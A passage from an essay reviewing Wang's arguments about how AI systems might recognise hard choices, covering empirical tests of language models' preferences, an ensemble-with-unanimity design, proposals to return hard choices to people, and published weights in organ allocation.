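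Wang thinks that failing to identify hard choices causes three problems for alignment, the effort to make AI act in line with human intentions and values. One is the blockage problem, in which engineers may have no correct weights to give the machine. If all ethics experts were certain that several ways of weighing efficiency against fairness were permissible, they could agree that a particular choice was hard, but a machine with one fixed weighting would treat it as easy.

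The untrustworthiness problem is that people might distrust a machine that treats no choice as hard. If Sartre's student had found it easy to choose between his mother and the war, we would suspect that something was wrong with him and might hesitate to let him decide for us. This problem seems the weakest of the three. People rely on plenty of software that treats no choice as hard, as Wang acknowledges, and a machine that hesitated convincingly would not necessarily choose any better.

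The unreliability problem affects training. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it while deliberating. The choice alone does not show which of these happened, so a machine cannot learn it from the choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that researchers usually make people state a preference between AI outputs, without letting them say that they cannot compare the two. Arbitrary answers can then make a fully rational person look irrational. Engineers could reduce this problem by adding "I cannot compare these" as an answer, though Wang doubts that most people could distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty.

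### When a language model says that a choice is hard

If the patient described her three treatments to a language model, the model might well answer that the choice was hard and explain why. Wang accepts this but denies that the model would have identified a hard choice. In Wang's view, it would be predicting what a decision-maker might say, without pursuing the patient's objectives or choosing between real treatments.

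That standard seems too demanding for an adviser. A doctor can recognise that a patient is torn without being torn herself. The model only needs to apply the label to the right choices, and Wang has better reason to doubt that it would.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this. They gave language models 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney and who could differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When they added the option of flipping a coin, the models rarely took it, while people took it considerably more often. Rewording the option, for instance as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", did not change the overall result.

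The researchers then trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. The best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as that of two much simpler statistical methods. None of the four models had chosen the coin before training. Afterwards they often did, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had chosen the coin.

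So the training made the models undecided more often, but mostly about the wrong cases. The task was also hard for a reason unrelated to values, since the examples described the two patients but not the person deciding. If people are undecided about different cases, the examples did not show whose indecision a model should predict. A person may also flip a coin because the patients seem equally deserving, or to avoid responsibility. A better test would ask one patient about her own values and then check whether the model could predict which choices she would find hard.

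### Running the small improvement test on a model

Another approach is to look for gaps in the preferences that a model's own choices reveal. Finding choices where the model is equally likely to give either answer is not enough because, as Wang points out, this could indicate equality or uncertainty just as well as incommensurability.

Wang's conclusion that behaviour alone can never separate these is partly too pessimistic. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) mentions a 2006 result by Eliaz and Ok, who weakened a standard consistency condition on choice to allow for incomplete preferences. Suppose a patient will accept either B or C when those are the only treatments. We then add B+, which is B with an extra month. If she had been indifferent between B and C, she would now accept only B+. If she drops B but still accepts C, she was not indifferent. Her choices across several menus can therefore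 rule out equality, but she might still have a preference that she has not discovered.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, provide a way to make the test quantitative. A language model gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. At the standard setting, the logarithm of the odds between two answers is the difference between their scores. If each treatment had a fixed score on every menu, then

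$$\ln\frac{P(B^+\text{ over }C)}{P(C\text{ over }B^+)}=\ln\frac{P(B^+\text{ over }B)}{P(B\text{ over }B^+)}+\ln\frac{P(B\text{ over }C)}{P(C\text{ over }B)}.$$

Suppose a model chooses B and C equally often and chooses B+ over B 99% of the time. If it had a fixed score for each treatment, B and C would have equal scores, so it should also choose B+ over C 99% of the time. If it chooses B+ over C only about half the time, it has no such fixed scores. Incommensurability would produce this pattern, but so would a model whose choices depend on an extra month only when the treatments are otherwise identical.

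Buchanan and Foster found signs of such sensitivity to context. They asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected those that were plainly worse. But adding a third investment that was worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two. Their measure of completeness is the probability that the model gives one of the permitted answers, so it cannot detect incommensurability. A model that replied "I can't rank these" would score lower for not following the format.

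Moral choices showed much less order. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or care for people's physical safety, which gave 21 pairs. Each model judged the pairs using six sets of examples and two orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, a single ranking of the principles fitted the model's more likely answer to every pair. The model followed the ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order in which the two wrongs appeared changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons.

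The researchers also checked whether each model could be drawing at random from several rankings, which is the check that bears most on incommensurability. If half of a model's rankings put treatment C above both B and B+, and the other half put C below both, the model would choose C half the time against either version of B, but would always choose B+ over B. Only 13 of the 60 sets of choices fitted any mixture of rankings, so most of the inconsistency did not come from switching between coherent rankings.

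When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to rank violations clearly, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. But the averaged rankings matched none of the separate ones, so a researcher who saw only the averages could mistake unstable answers for settled values.

The models had to answer with a single number before doing any reasoning, so these results show inconsistency rather than incompleteness. The study would be worth repeating with models that reason first and are allowed to answer that neither wrong is worse. Each time a model gives that answer, the small improvement test could follow.

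### Several scoring functions and a rule of unanimity

Engineers could also deliberately build a machine with incomplete preferences. Wang suggests using an ensemble, a group of machine-learning models whose outputs are combined, usually by a vote. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who say that a person who could permissibly prefer either option is like a jury whose members disagree.

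To build the ensemble, engineers choose several scoring functions, each with a different permissible set of weights. The machine scores both options with every function. Like a person with several utility functions, it prefers an option only if every function scores it higher. If every function scores the options equally, the machine is indifferent, and if the functions disagree, it reports that the choice is hard.

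The table applies this to the treatments, with weights of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 on years and the rest on independence. Treatment E gives five years and an independence rating of 4. Each entry shows which treatment scores higher and by how much.

| Choice | Weight 0.45 | Weight 0.55 | Weight 0.65 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or C | C by 0.85 | C by 0.15 | B by 0.55 | Hard |
| B with an extra month, or C | C by 0.81 | C by 0.10 | B by 0.60 | Hard |
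| B with two extra years, or C | B by 0.05 | B by 0.95 | B by 1.85 | Prefer B |
| B or E | B by 1 | B by 1 | B by 1 | Prefer B |

The machine passes the small improvement test. An extra month does not settle the choice between B and C, but two extra years do. A majority vote among the three functions would not work, because two of them rank C higher, so the machine would report a preference for C instead of a hard choice.

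The ensemble shows that a machine built on numbers can represent incommensurability. But the machine can classify a choice as hard only after engineers have decided which weights are permissible, and its result follows from their judgement about the range of acceptable trade-offs. If they left out the weight of 0.65, it would report a clear preference for C.

It also gives the same output whether the weights stand for several permissible views or for guesses about one correct view. Wang thinks this difference is fundamental, because if several views are permissible, there is no correct weighting to find. As with the range of regret scores, asking the patient more questions helps only when the weights are guesses about one correct view.

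### Returning hard choices to people

Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that if machines are to make choices for us and share our values, they should recognise hard choices too. Wang quotes Chang as saying that a machine facing a hard choice should "halt its processing and await human input". Chang allows a machine to flip a coin when it is uncertain or when options cannot be compared, but not when they are on a par. Wang disagrees about minor cases and sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona.

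In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) explains how people's answers would shape later decisions. Suppose hiring software reports that two candidates are on a par, one more productive and the other a more creative team member. If the hiring committee commits the firm to productivity, the software raises the weight on productivity just enough to put the productive candidate ahead, and it applies the new weight to later candidates. If the committee picks someone without making a commitment, the software records the choice but leaves the weights unchanged. On Chang's view, only a real commitment gives the firm a new reason, so predicting what the committee would commit to is not enough.

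The ensemble could work similarly. If the patient chose C over B and committed to independence, the software could drop the weight of 0.65. C would then beat B under both remaining weights. A choice between A and C would still be hard, because C scores higher under the weight of 0.45 and A scores higher under the weight of 0.55.

This suits a patient who makes several decisions about her own care, or a firm that hires repeatedly. It suits a hospital less well, because one patient's commitment to independence gives the hospital no reason to weight independence more heavily for the next patient. Two hospitals that began with the same weights could also end up treating identical patients differently because they had faced different hard cases first.

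In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that commitments can guide robots at all. A robot has no authority to create new reasons by committing to something. Its designers could program it to always choose one kind of option over another, but then it would not recognise the choice as hard, and it could still get stuck when someone improved the other option. The designers may also have no right to commit the people who use the robot. A delivery robot could stop and phone its user for a decision, but that would make it less autonomous.

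They add that parity would be hard for a machine to learn because it is not transitive. B may be on a par with C, and C with B+, even though B+ is better than B. Training data would therefore have to label pairs of options, and there are far more pairs than options. The ensemble avoids much of this difficulty because three sets of weights are enough to classify every pair of treatments.

Laitinen and Sahlgren also consider a simpler policy, in which the robot treats the options in a hard choice as good enough and flips a coin. This works for a single choice, but over several choices the robot could fall into the same money pump as the patient, unless it followed Thornley's policy of never accepting anything worse than an option it had turned down.

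Wang's main objection to handing choices back is practical. Suppose a self-driving car picks a path ten times a second and one choice in a hundred is hard. It would have to consult its passenger six times a minute, often with no time to wait for an answer. Wang expects the same difficulty in automated trading, in some medical uses and in war. Chang accepts that the proposal would make AI too slow for some purposes and replies that AI may not suit fields full of hard choices. That is a reasonable answer for foster care, where a decision can wait a day, but it is less convincing for driving, because a human driver has no time to deliberate either.

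Kozlovski's *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (2023) gives a reason to accept some delay. When someone chooses between becoming a musician and an accountant, there may be no right answer, and by choosing she helps decide what kind of person she is. If she lets an algorithm choose, she gives up that power. The argument is strong for choices about one's own life, and it supports returning the choice of treatment to the patient. It does not show that an official should decide afresh each time a donated liver becomes available, because the official's own life is not at stake. Kozlovski also thinks whole societies face hard choices, such as whether to give priority to the worst off. A society could make that choice once, by adopting a rule.

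### The case for published weights

Organ allocation shows how such a rule can work. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. Sending livers farther gives patients in different regions more equal access, but it increases transport time and medical risk. The researchers plotted deaths, regional differences and transport distances under each policy, and left the choice between the Pareto-optimal policies to policymakers. Once policymakers choose, an algorithm ranks the candidates for each liver. One of the simulated policies ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance.

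Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is one point for every 200 miles. A patient with an urgency of 30 who lives 100 miles away scores 29.5, and a patient with an urgency of 32 who lives 600 miles away scores 29. The nearer patient gets the liver. The other patient's doctor can see why and argue that the penalty is too high. At one point for every 300 miles, the scores would be 29.7 and 30, and the more distant patient would get it.

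A committee that judged each case separately could also give reasons, but it would be harder to show that the committee had weighed distance differently last month. A published weight applies equally to everyone, and the people who set it do not know which patients will benefit from it. Because Britain's government published its price for a blackout, critics could see that the price was out of date, although that did not make the government change it.

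Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for undesirable variation in judgement, such as different sentences for similar crimes. Chang replies that some of this variation is legitimate, because a hard case can have several acceptable answers. If two foster homes are on a par, a court does no wrong by choosing either. But a long series of acceptable choices can be unfair. If a committee resolved every hard case in favour of patients from one district, each decision might be defensible by itself, while patients from elsewhere would have a serious complaint about the pattern. A fixed rule makes such a pattern easier to find and challenge.

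Publishing a weight does not make it correct. If several penalties for distance are permissible and policymakers choose one, a regret score based on it measures how far a decision departed from their policy, not what the patient who was refused the liver lost. Policymakers could say this openly and publish the other penalties they considered acceptable alongside the one they chose. Software could then mark each case in which another acceptable penalty would have sent the liver to a different patient. The liver would still go out without delay, and reviewers could later check whether decisions in the marked cases had consistently favoured the same group of patients.
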